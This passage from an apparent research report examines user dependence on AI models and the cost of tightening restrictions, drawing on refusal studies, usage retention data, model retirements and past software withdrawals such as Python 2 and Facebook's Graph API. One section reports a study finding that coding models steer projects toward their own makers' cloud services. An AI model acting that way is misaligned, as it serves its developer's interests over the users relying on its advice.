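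Real users meet refusals repeatedly, among many ordinary answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore showed each of 599 people 18 questions with answers. One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either two or four, with or without a short reason. The remaining answers were prepared in advance, some true and some false.

Participants preferred even the false answers to refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were twice as common, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. If a company tightens a filter so much that users are often refused, explaining each refusal may no longer help much.

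Yet the groups' overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly. The participants who were refused had never used the version without refusals, so they were in roughly the same position as customers who join after a strict launch. Their ratings are modest evidence that people will tolerate occasional refusals if they have nothing more permissive to compare them with. If so, a company loses little goodwill by restricting a product from the start, which partly supports the claim that it loses more by adding restrictions later.

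Unlike the average participant, a minority with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not danger. Users may resent a chatbot more when they believe it knows the answer but will not give it.

The session took about 17 minutes, with no work at stake. Refusals can mean something different in a longer relationship. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues for studying them as part of a continuing interaction, using the example of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support.

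### Comparing removal with never offering

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues took away a capability that participants had been using. A direct test would randomly assign new users to the strict or the permissive launch compared earlier. Once both groups had the filter, the researchers would compare cancellations, complaints, attempts to get around it and time spent repairing broken work. A third group that never got the filter would let them measure the restriction's effect on each of the other two.

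An AI company could run such a test on its own customers, but it could hardly justify giving people a dangerous capability to see how they react to losing it. It could instead use a harmless feature, such as a longer memory, and tell some users that it was removing the feature for safety and others that it was doing so to save money. But the safety explanation would be false unless the company could find a feature with a real but minor risk.

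Until someone publishes such a test, each of the older experiments can stand in for part of it. The mug markets compare people who have something with people who never had it, but the sellers chose to give up their mugs and were paid, while users who lose a feature usually get neither a choice nor compensation. The stories about wages describe an imposed loss, but participants only imagined it. The driving studies involve a safety restriction, but they compare certain restrictions with uncertain ones rather than late restrictions with early ones. Studies of the companion chatbot Replika followed the real removal of a feature, but the company, not the researchers, decided when it happened.

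The laboratory experiments were all too short for participants to come to depend on what they might lose. If dependence causes most of the harm from late restrictions, these experiments could greatly understate that harm, even if they overstate how strongly people feel about the loss itself.

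## Measurements of how dependent users are on particular models

Usage records cover months or years, far longer than a laboratory session. They show that most people who try a model soon stop using it, but many programs keep calling a model even after its developer has shut it down.

### How long people keep using a model

The largest public records come from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to hundreds of models from different developers through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from the service. It grouped each model's users into cohorts by when they first used the model, then plotted the share of each cohort using it one month later, two months later and so on. If this retention curve drops steeply towards zero, most of the cohort was only trying the model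 out, but if it drops and then levels off, some users have settled on the model. The curve can also rise, because people who skip a month and come back are counted again.

Most of the retention curves drop quickly, but about 40% of the people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, as were about 40% of those who first used Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. For GPT-4o Mini, only the cohort from its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a cohort that stayed.

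Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the exceptions to how well a model fits a user's needs. A new model is sometimes the first that can do a particular job, and people who were waiting for it build their systems around it. People who arrive later can choose among several adequate models and keep switching. If this is right, the most dependent users tend to be early adopters, who after a permissive launch are also the ones who used the model before any restrictions were tightened. But people who adopt a model in its first weeks may be more committed users who would have stayed longer with any model.

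Two of the study's five authors work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the other three at OpenRouter, and the study recommends early retention to investors as a sign of lasting advantage. A bigger problem for measuring dependence is that OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy. Customers change models by selecting a different name, with no new account or contract, and people who sign up for such a service probably want variety. Retention is therefore likely to be higher among customers who buy directly from a developer. Customers who stay with one model on OpenRouter probably do so because they prefer it, since little stops them from leaving.

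Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used a larger set of OpenRouter records, running from January 2024 to April 2026. They followed new users of five developers' models for twelve weeks. Depending on the developer, between 41% and 58% came back at least once, and between 6.4% (Meta) and 12.8% (Anthropic) were active in the twelfth week. For any single model, as opposed to all of a developer's models, the share active in that week was only about 5%.

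That 5% is compatible with the earlier 40%, which describes two of the best cohorts and counts anyone who used the model at any time in the fifth month. The 5% averages over good and bad cohorts and counts only people active in one particular week, so it misses most of those who use a model once a month. Borri and colleagues also found that experienced OpenRouter users were more likely than others to be active in the twelfth week (6.9% versus 4.4%), which lends some support to the idea that committed users stay longer with whatever they adopt.

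Half of all accounts were active on three days or fewer in total, so much of this turnover comes from the many people who tried the service and left, rather than from people switching to a rival. Borri and colleagues report that 70% of accounts used at least two "providers", but only 60% used at least two models. That is possible only if "provider" includes companies that host other developers' models, so the 70% does not show how many people moved between competing developers.

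The most used models change faster than the most used developers. Near the end of the period, only 35% of the top ten models were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 85% of the top ten developers. Applications also tend to use fewer different models than people do. In April 2026, only 35.8% of applications used more than one.

Chatbot users often use more than one product. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, 82.4% had used at least two models in the past six months and 52.9% at least three. The respondents were more interested in technology than the general public, so these shares are probably too high for ordinary users. People who already use two products are probably the most likely to leave when one tightens its restrictions, but if they use them for different tasks, one may not be able to replace the other.

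### What it costs to move a conversation

When someone continues a long conversation with a model, the software usually sends the whole history again with each new question. The provider can cache, or store, the results of processing the repeated part and charge much less for it the next time. A rival doesn't have these stored results, so it has to process the full history at its normal price.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured how caching affects the cost of switching models. They sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and to an Alibaba Qwen model that did not, with 20 rounds at each history length. They then compared Qwen's charge with DeepSeek's charges with and without its cache.

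| Length of history | Qwen's charge compared with DeepSeek's cached charge | Qwen's charge compared with DeepSeek's uncached charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% higher | 46.8% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% higher | 44.3% lower |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% higher | 44.2% lower |

The cached comparison applies to someone in the middle of a conversation who is considering asking the next question elsewhere. The uncached comparison applies once DeepSeek has deleted its cache of the conversation, because the user then pays full price with either provider. Lu and colleagues conclude that the premium is the value of the old provider's cache and that the new provider imposes no penalty. At 100,000 tokens, Qwen's uncached price per token was about 20 times DeepSeek's cached price, and Qwen split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Together these would make Qwen about 28 times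 as expensive, but the actual ratio was about 25 because DeepSeek also charges full price for the new question and its answer.

The obstacle is smaller than the percentages suggest. At the Qwen prices Lu and colleagues list, reading the 200,000-token history costs roughly three US cents, and the user pays this only once because Qwen can then cache the history. Even at the $10 per million input tokens Taboga gives for Claude Fable 5, it would cost about $2. A company with millions of open conversations might care about this cost, but a single user hardly would. The wait is more noticeable. At the longest length, Qwen took about 71 seconds to start answering, compared with 1.5 seconds for DeepSeek with its cache. Most of that gap is because Qwen is slower in general. It took 41 seconds even with the history cached.

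The experiment covered only two providers, and it measured price and speed but not whether the new model used the history equally well. Switching providers takes additional work for agents, which act through external tools. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that providers use their own formats for tool calls, so developers still have to write adapters when they switch. A shared standard called MCP reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it.

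### Whether coding models steer projects towards their makers

A model that writes software can make a customer dependent on its maker's other products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or passing messages between programs, for which several companies sell comparable services. Ten of the 13 models had ties to a company selling such services, and the other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. The researchers measured bias as the difference between how often a model used its own company's services and how often the controls used them.

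When the models answered a single request, six of the ten showed a statistically significant bias, the largest being 18.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they worked as agents to build a ten-file project, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias grew to 39.2 points. Listing the alternatives in the prompt reduced the bias of some models and increased that of others.

Four of the ten files did jobs that did not depend on the service used in the first file, such as translating text in a messaging project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had started with a Google service, it also chose Google for 90.3% of the choices in those later files. This overstates the influence of the first choice, because it includes cases in which the model would have picked Google anyway. Qwen 3.6 Plus started only 4.5% of its projects with an Alibaba service, but in those projects it chose Alibaba for 77.8% of the later choices.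 That figure comes from only about nine projects.

Catal and colleagues warn that their results do not show intent, and they did not test how hard the services were to replace afterwards. They also describe dependence on a company's cloud services, not on its model. A business whose software stores files with Google can stop using Gemini and keep the storage. Such a bias could make leaving Google altogether more expensive, but it adds little to the harm of a new restriction on Gemini.

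### What happens when a model disappears or changes

Developers often retire old models, which forces every program that uses them to change. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for edits that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these edits came after the shutdown date, and the median edit came 39 days after it. Two people read a sample and classed 40% of the late edits as repairs to working products and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Kim could not count programs that nobody ever fixed, or edits that did not name the old model.

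The change needed was usually too small to explain the delay. In 78% of cases the program only sent prompts to the model, and the median edit to such a program added six lines. Programs that used tools needed 63 new lines, those that searched a collection of documents needed 155, and those built on a fine-tuned model needed 693. The programs that were harder to change did not move much earlier, so inattention seems to explain much of the delay.

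Longer notice was associated with earlier action and may have led to it. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, 13% of edits came late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late edit by a little over 60%. The comparison is imperfect because programmers had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, which may have made them plan ahead. A developer that has just discovered a danger may be unable to give any notice, so businesses could suffer weeks of disruption even if adapting takes only a few lines of code.

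Few customers left their provider when a model was retired. Among edits that named the replacement, 8% moved to a different provider and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Whether the program had broken made no difference. The low rate of switching could mean that customers depend on their provider, but the provider's own successor model was usually also the easiest replacement. If a restriction applies to every current model from that provider, a customer who needs the blocked use has no successor to move to. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how many would leave if restrictions were tightened.

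Changing a model's name in the code restores the service but may not restore the old behaviour. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left results stable or improved them, but in 22.9% of cases performance got worse. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim. These models are old, but people probably still rely on defaults that they never asked for and may not have noticed. Permissiveness is one such default, since few developers would think to tell a model to keep answering questions it already answers.

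Prompts that developers have carefully tuned to one model are among the obstacles to switching that Taboga lists. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that this obstacle is modest on average:

- In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts derived from a model's own work improved its results by 3.5 percentage points, and prompts derived from another model's work by 1.3.
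- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that prompts tuned for one model reduced another's accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a language-reasoning test.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts between models in 49 combinations, and 31 of them still improved the results.

A prompt tuned for one model therefore seems to lose much of its benefit when used with another, but it seldom performs much worse there than an untuned prompt would. Averages can still hide serious failures in particular programs, and many developers may not look for them. Only 4.5% of the edit descriptions that Kim examined mentioned testing the new model's answers.

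### Dependence on what a model permits

Cached conversations and cloud services tie customers to a provider. Fine-tuning, unstated defaults and attachment like that some users felt to GPT-4o tie them to one model. How much a safety restriction harms someone depends instead on whether they need the behaviour it blocks. A biology filter may never stop a question from a programmer who would find it very hard to leave Claude, while a virologist who could switch providers in an afternoon may have no use for any model that refuses to discuss viruses.

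*Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, similarly distinguishes withdrawing a companion from changing the model behind it or limiting what users may do with it. For instance, teenagers kept their access to Character.AI when the company restricted romantic and mature conversations for them.

There is little evidence about how much users of general-purpose models depend on a permitted behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) provides one small example. It ran the same prompts by hand on several versions of Claude, including one prompt that asked for a structured data record but left out some of the data. The older Haiku 3.5 produced the record anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty one because of security concerns. A program relying on the older behaviour would have received a valid but useless answer. Because this was a single prompt compared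 across different models, it does not show how often a new filter on an existing model would break software.

Records of what people ask about can at least show how much use a restriction might affect. OpenRouter sorts a sample of about 0.25% of prompts by subject, and Aubakirova and colleagues report that 15.4% of the tokens in the roleplay category concerned adult content. A ban on such content would affect a good deal of use, but the figure does not show how many of these users would reword their requests, move to another model or do without. Retention curves do not show this either, because they count a customer who left because of a new filter the same way as one who left after finishing a project.

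## How long it took to withdraw older software and interfaces

Makers of programming languages, browsers and online platforms have been withdrawing older software and interfaces for decades. Some withdrawals took longer than any current AI model has been on sale, so they can show what happens when users ignore a deadline for years.

### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, worked on code that many other programs used, and found that even a trivial change could make some distant program fail. His colleague Titus Winters gave the name Hyrum's law to the observation that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its makers promised.

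Suppose a company offers an interface that returns a list of a shop's customers. The documentation doesn't specify an order, but the list has always run from oldest customer to newest. One programmer therefore writes a program that sends a welcome message each day to the last customer on the list. Another sets her program to stop waiting after two seconds, because the list has always arrived within one. The company then sorts the list alphabetically and adds a security check that takes three seconds. It has broken no promise, but the first program now sends its message every day to whoever is last alphabetically, and the second stops working.

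Which questions an AI model will answer is also an observable behaviour. A developer can reserve the right to restrict the model at any time, which may affect how fair users think a later restriction is, but users can still write software that depends on its answers.

Hyrum's law predicts that somebody will depend on any given behaviour of a widely used system, but not how many people will or how much they would lose if it changed. One dependent program in a million is enough to satisfy it. A developer can therefore expect any tightening of a popular model to break something, but the law gives no reason to expect enough damage to delay the change.

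### Python 2

The volunteers who maintain the programming language Python released Python 2.0 in 2000 and began work on an incompatible successor, Python 3, in 2006. According to their own account, *Sunsetting Python 2*, they announced in 2008 that support for the old version would end in 2015. By 2014 many users had still not upgraded, so the volunteers moved the date to 2020. Support ended on 1 January 2020, about twelve years after the announcement instead of seven.

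*PEP 373*, the official release schedule that Peterson (2008) wrote and later updated, explains that support for Python 2 was extended to relieve the worries of users who could not yet migrate. The extension also helped vendors who would have to support Python 2 for years anyway. Users who stayed on Python 2 got more time, but the maintainers refused to produce a Python 2.8.

Coghlan (2012), in *Python 3 Q & A*, gives a core developer's view of why people were slow to move to Python 3. The new version helped future users more obviously than existing ones. For existing users, especially those who maintained shared libraries, switching took more work at first than it would save them for years.

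The hardest change was to how Python handles text. Python 2 let programs mix text with raw data, and could corrupt text without warning when a program joined pieces stored in different formats. Python 3 keeps text and raw data apart and usually stops with an error when a program mixes the two. But some programmers had never run into the problem, and others had already built workarounds, which Python 3 broke. As with a safety restriction, the change therefore often burdened people who did not benefit from it.

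In Python 3.5, released in September 2015, the developers restored a way of inserting values into raw data that they had dropped from Python 3. Coghlan writes that after that release, people largely stopped questioning the developers' stewardship of the language. He does not attribute the change to this one feature, but the episode is compatible with the idea that a partial reversal can help a withdrawal succeed.

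Programs soon came to depend on Python 3 too. Coghlan describes a feature of its raw-data type that, in hindsight, the developers should have changed before release. They are now very unlikely to change it because existing programs rely on it.

The twelve years are an imperfect guide to hosted AI models, because the volunteers could end their support for Python 2 but could not switch it off. In that respect it was more like a model with open weights. Python 2 programs kept running in 2020 without security fixes from the volunteers, and some companies sold extended support. Users could ignore the first deadline with little immediate consequence, which may be one reason so many did.

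### Facebook's first Graph API

Facebook's Graph API is a closer parallel. Facebook ran the interface on its own computers and launched it with few restrictions. After learning that outside developers were misusing it, the company restricted it, largely to protect people other than those developers. The fullest account is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), a set of allegations in a case that Facebook settled.

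The first version of Facebook's interface for outside apps opened in April 2010. When somebody installed an app, its developer could collect information about that person and their friends, including birthdays, photos, relationships and work histories. Only the person installing the app had to agree. Friends could opt out on a separate settings page, but very few did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that this deceived users. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order not to misrepresent how much control users had over their information.

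By August 2013 Facebook had decided to end apps' access to friends' data. An audit the next month found that a set of apps had made hundreds of millions of requests for data in 30 days. One app had made more than 450 million, about 33 for each of its monthly users. An employee commented that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". Some apps were apparently collecting data just because they could, so heavy use was not good evidence that an app needed the data.

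On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced a second version of its interface, which did not give apps friends' data. New apps had to use it, while existing apps had a year to move. Facebook (2018) told two German parliamentary committees that it made the change because users worried about sharing information with apps and wanted more control. It also began to review apps that asked for more than basic information, and over the next four years it rejected more than half of those submitted for review.

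Facebook's one-year grace period for existing apps harmed some users. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, had launched a personality app called "thisisyourdigitallife" in November 2013, so it could collect friends' data until May 2015. According to the *Complaint* (2019) filed by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, an academic researcher (Kogan) and the data analytics firm Cambridge Analytica reached an agreement through affiliated companies in June 2014. That was less than two months after Facebook had announced the end of the access that made his app valuable.

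About 300,000 people installed Kogan's app, according to Facebook's *Questions for the Record* (2018), a set of answers to a US senator. Only 65 people in Germany installed it, but Facebook estimated that it could have exposed the data of up to 309,815 others. Facebook's new review process rejected a second version of the app, according to the same answers, but the grace period still protected the old version. This gave developers time to adjust but left people who had never installed the app at risk.

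Access ended in stages:

| Who had access to friends' data | When it ended |
|---|---|
| New apps | Never had it after 30 April 2014 |
| Most existing apps | 30 April or May 2015 |
| Fewer than 100 companies with extensions | Within six months after May 2015 |
| One company with a longer extension | January 2016 |
| A few companies with access left over from a test | June 2018 |

*Facebook says 61 apps got extensions for collecting user data* (Barth, 2018) reports that 61 developers received extensions, and that the longest went to Serotek, which made an accessibility app. Facebook described the extensions as extra time to comply. It said that fewer than ten companies could in theory have used the leftover test access, and that it knew of none that had.

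The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook privately let more than two dozen developers, including gaming, retail and dating companies, keep using the old interface, and that some kept access to friends' data for years. It also alleged that Facebook took into account how much money developers brought in. In 2013 the company considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising and asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data.

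If the allegations are right, dependence was not the only cause of delay. A small developer that badly needed the data could have lost access on schedule, while a large advertiser that could have managed without it had its case considered. An AI company deciding which customers to exempt from a new filter would face the same temptation to favor its largest customers, since they often also have the best-documented needs.

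Even so, most of the withdrawal happened on schedule. In 2014 more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day, so extensions for fewer than 100 companies were rare exceptions. Facebook had let developers build on this data for years, and it still took the data away from nearly all of them with twelve months' notice. This counts against the strong claim that a permissive launch makes later restrictions impossible. But the general cut-off came about 20 months after the internal decision, and the last known access ended almost five years after that decision. Few AI companies have been as hard for outside developers to leave as Facebook was then.

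Restricting Facebook's interface could not recover data that developers had already collected through it. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook's records were too poor to establish where most of the data had gone or what developers had done with it. Similarly, a new filter on a hosted AI model blocks future answers but cannot remove dangerous instructions that someone has already saved.

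Facebook moved faster once the harm was public. In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, it restricted several more interfaces and announced that it would withdraw Instagram's interface in July. Developers presumably depended on these interfaces too, but by then Facebook had more to fear from regulators and the public than from developers.

In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty and accept new restrictions for violating the 2012 order. Part of the case was that Facebook had told the public that apps would stop collecting friends' data, but had not told users that existing apps could continue for a year and selected companies for longer. A grace period can be defensible, but the people still at risk during it need to know about it.

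The legal case is still unresolved in Canada, where 272 people installed Kogan's app and Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000 people. A trial judge dismissed the Privacy Commissioner's case in 2023, but the Federal Court of Appeal ruled for the Commissioner on appeal. CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest law clinic, reported that the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case on 19 March 2026, more than a decade after the general cut-off, and reserved judgment.

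### Three withdrawals by browser makers

Browser makers have tried to withdraw several technologies for the sake of security or privacy, with very different results.

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and the organisations that issue these sign the fingerprint rather than the whole certificate. If a forger can make two certificates with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the fraudulent one. Cryptographers described weaknesses in SHA-1 long before researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint. By then, browser makers had already begun rejecting SHA-1 certificates, and a stronger family of hash functions, SHA-2, was available. Most website owners only had to obtain a new certificate. The stragglers included businesses with old equipment,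 such as payment terminals, that could not use SHA-2.

TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. By the time Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1, most websites already supported a newer version. The companies briefly postponed the change during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly because some government websites with health information still used the old versions, but later dropped both versions.

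Third-party cookies let an advertising company recognise the same person on different websites. Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting them, postponed the deadline several times, then abandoned the plan. It had developed other tools for targeting and measuring advertisements, but many advertisers and publishers considered them inadequate. Britain's competition regulator also worried that the change would favour Google's own advertising business.

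| Withdrawal | Replacement | Main cause of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 2 | Python 3, after rewriting code | Users had not upgraded | Support ended five years after the first deadline |
| SHA-1 certificates | SHA-2 certificates | Old equipment | Browsers stopped accepting them |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | Newer versions of TLS | The pandemic | Browsers dropped both after a short postponement |
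| Third-party cookies in Chrome | New advertising tools, which many rejected | Objections from advertisers and a regulator | Google abandoned the removal |
| Friends' data in Facebook's Graph API | None for the data itself | Extensions for selected companies | Most apps lost access on time, a few kept it for years |

### What made some withdrawals easier

Having a ready replacement seems to have mattered most. When a website moved from SHA-1 to SHA-2, visitors got the same pages as before. Python 3 could do the same jobs as Python 2, but only after someone rewrote the program. The Chrome plan failed partly because advertisers did not accept the substitute.

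This is discouraging for safety restrictions on AI. SHA-1 and the old versions of TLS were unsafe ways of doing something harmless, so their makers could offer a safer replacement. When a developer stops a model from answering certain questions about viruses, the answers themselves are dangerous. The developer can still provide them to vetted users through a trusted access programme, but everyone else is left without a substitute, as Facebook's app developers were when they lost access to data about users' friends.

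Joint action by browser makers helped because it left customers with no other main browser to switch to. If only one browser blocks a bank's website, customers may blame the browser and use another, but if all the main browsers block it, the bank has to update its website. The same applies to AI companies that tighten restrictions together, except where customers can run an open-weight model instead.

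The cookie case shows that joint action by competitors does not remove all resistance to a restriction. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were already blocking third-party cookies by default, so Google had little reason to fear that users would leave Chrome for a browser that allowed them. Businesses that earned money from the cookies resisted, and their objection was stronger because Google stood to profit from the removal. A company whose safety restriction also hurts its competitors should expect similar suspicion, even if its safety reasons are sincere.

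Proof of harm sped up Facebook's later restrictions, but browser makers acted against SHA-1 while its weakness was still theoretical. They could do so because cryptographers broadly agreed that a practical attack would come, and because the replacement was easy to adopt. AI developers often have neither advantage. People disagree about how much a chatbot's answers would help somebody make a weapon, and demonstrating the harm could itself be a catastrophe.

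Five cases are too few to separate these influences. The TLS withdrawal, for example, had both a good replacement and joint action, so it doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

### Notices and planned outages

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* draws on three software engineering studies of how a company can withdraw an interface with less disruption. Yasmin and colleagues (2020) examined web interfaces and argue that a company should first mark an interface as deprecated and remove it only later, with timely warnings and information about alternatives. Brito and colleagues (2018) emphasise the value of replacement messages, which tell programmers what to use instead. Kao and colleagues (2022) look at how the interface's maker can balance its own effort against the help its users get in migrating.

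All of this depends on programmers reading the notices. Kim's study of retired AI models suggests that many do not, or that they put off the work until something breaks. The Python volunteers publicised their deadline at conferences, on mailing lists, in textbooks and on social media, yet their page about it still includes an answer for readers who have only just heard of it.

A planned outage, or brownout, is a harder warning to miss. The company switches the old interface off for a short, announced period, switches it back on, and later removes it for good. GitHub, a code-hosting service, did this before it stopped accepting account passwords for Git, the tool that transfers code to and from the service. Programs that still used a password failed during the outages. Once passwords worked again, the programs' owners could find the cause and switch to an access token, a separate credential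 that they can limit or revoke.

The technique reveals dependencies that neither side knew about. If Hyrum's law holds, a company cannot list everything that relies on a behaviour, but it can turn the behaviour off for an hour and see who complains. An AI developer could apply a planned filter for an hour at a time before making it permanent. Businesses would learn which of their products the filter breaks, and the developer would learn how many harmless requests it blocks.

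An hour-long brownout may be trivial for a website but serious for a hospital. Brownouts also work only when the developer can safely leave the old behaviour in place between outages. If the developer has just discovered that a model gives dangerous help, switching the filter off again would expose the public to the danger, and attackers might learn exactly what to ask for. The developer could still apply the filter at once, then relax it for vetted customers whose work it had broken.

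Repeated postponement can undo the effect of any warning. When Python's 2015 deadline was postponed in 2014, people who had ignored it learned that they had been right not to hurry. Website owners who prepared early for the end of third-party cookies in Chrome did work that turned out to be unnecessary. Laurin and colleagues' experiments suggest that postponement can also provoke resistance, because people resisted restrictions that might not happen. A brownout may help here too, because once a company has switched something off, it is hard to keep doubting that it will do so again.

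### The withdrawals nobody remembers

These five cases are well known partly because they were difficult or affected many people. When a company removes an old feature and the few remaining users move to the new one within a week, people rarely write about it and regulators rarely complain. The five cases therefore make withdrawal look slower and more contentious than it usually is.

A second omission has the opposite effect. A company may decide that removing a feature would cause too much trouble and never announce a date. Dependence has its strongest effect in such cases, but they leave no missed deadline to count. Facebook had decided by August 2013 to end access to friends' data, and it announced the change the following April. If it had decided to keep that access, outsiders might never have known that it had considered ending it.

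Large platforms publish dated deprecation notices, including many that attracted no attention. Researchers could include these overlooked cases by following each notice to its outcome and counting how many deadlines held. To include restrictions that companies considered but dropped, they would also need the companies' records.

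## Usage limits and prices that companies tried to tighten

AI companies change usage limits and prices every few months, so outsiders can follow several attempts to tighten them from announcement to outcome. Most of these attempts are commercial. Their relevance to safety restrictions depends on why the companies kept the changes or backed down.

### Claude Fable 5 on subscription plans

Anthropic sells Claude in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee ($20 for Pro, $100 or $200 for Max) to use the models up to a limit. Other customers pay per token. Subscribers who reach their limit can buy usage credits to continue, which works much like paying per token.

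When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, so it gave subscribers access in stages. Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans would include the model at no extra cost through 22 June, after which subscribers would need credits. Anthropic said it would extend the period "if capacity allows" and hoped to make the model a standard part of subscriptions later. Subscribers were therefore told when and why access would tighten on the day they got it.

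The government-ordered suspension cut this period short after three days. Anthropic then set a new end date when the model returned, and moved it repeatedly:

| Announcement | When Fable 5 would leave subscription plans |
|---|---|
| 9 June | After 22 June |
| 30 June | After 7 July |
| 7 July | After 12 July |
| 12 July | After 19 July |
| 18 July | Never on Max and Team Premium, after 19 July on Pro and Team Standard |

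Subscribers on the more expensive plans could still use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5. Those on the cheaper plans had to buy credits, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) offered them $100 in free credits to start. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, so this covered at most two million output tokens. The free credits expired on 17 September.

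Anthropic partly reversed its plan. Max subscribers kept a model they had been due to lose, while Pro subscribers lost it about four weeks later than the launch announcement had said. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) welcomed the certainty of the new terms, while The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* called them a cut. Anthropic has still not restored the model to the cheaper plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers also need credits for its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, except during temporary launch offers.

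### Anger, a rival or a shortage of computers

Sharma (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*, attributes the first extension to users' anger. Anthropic announced the extension only hours before the deadline, which looks like a late change of mind. But nobody outside the company knows how many subscribers had complained or cancelled, and Anthropic had said from the start that it might extend the promotion.

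A rival's release fits the timing of the later concessions better. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) shows that OpenAI announced the public release of GPT-5.6 within hours of Anthropic's first extension. The model came out on 9 July, and the second extension followed three days later. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) attributed that extension to GPT-5.6 and thought OpenAI was winning users simply because access to Fable was so uncertain. When Anthropic made Fable 5 permanent on some plans, Willison asked in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

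Anthropic's explanation was unexpectedly high demand and limited computing power. This is plausible, because the company had loosened limits before when it gained computing power. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced more than 300 megawatts of new computing capacity. The same day, the company doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped reducing them at busy times for Pro and Max subscribers.

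However, a company partly chooses how much capacity to give subscribers. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training new models to free up chips for Fable 5. When a strong rival appears, a company may decide that keeping subscribers matters more than training, and free up capacity it seemed to lack a week earlier.

Competition probably explains most of the timing, and scarce computing power explains which subscribers benefited. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the version closest to Fable 5, came with a standard ChatGPT subscription. It should therefore have tempted Anthropic's $20 Pro subscribers too. Yet Anthropic moved them to credits and kept Fable 5 included for subscribers paying five or ten times as much. Pro subscribers had at least as much reason to be angry, but each brought in less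 money.

### When a temporary allowance becomes normal

Kahneman and colleagues' survey suggested that people do not treat recent terms as the standard if those terms were explicitly temporary. Anthropic was very explicit that its terms for Fable 5 were temporary, but subscribers still objected. By 7 July they had been able to use the model for only about ten days in total. Willison wrote that many people were losing sleep trying to make the most of it before they lost access.

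Some of this anger may have had other causes. Anthropic had promised two weeks, but the suspension cut that to three days, and the replacement was one week at half the usual limits. Some subscribers may also have believed that a paid plan should include the company's best model, whatever the launch announcement said.

A temporary bonus for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a cleaner example. On 13 May 2026 the company raised their weekly limits by 50%. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave 19 July as the end date, and a later version of the page gave 31 August. According to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits*, the company extended the bonus four times, and the extensions had made the higher limits feel normal.

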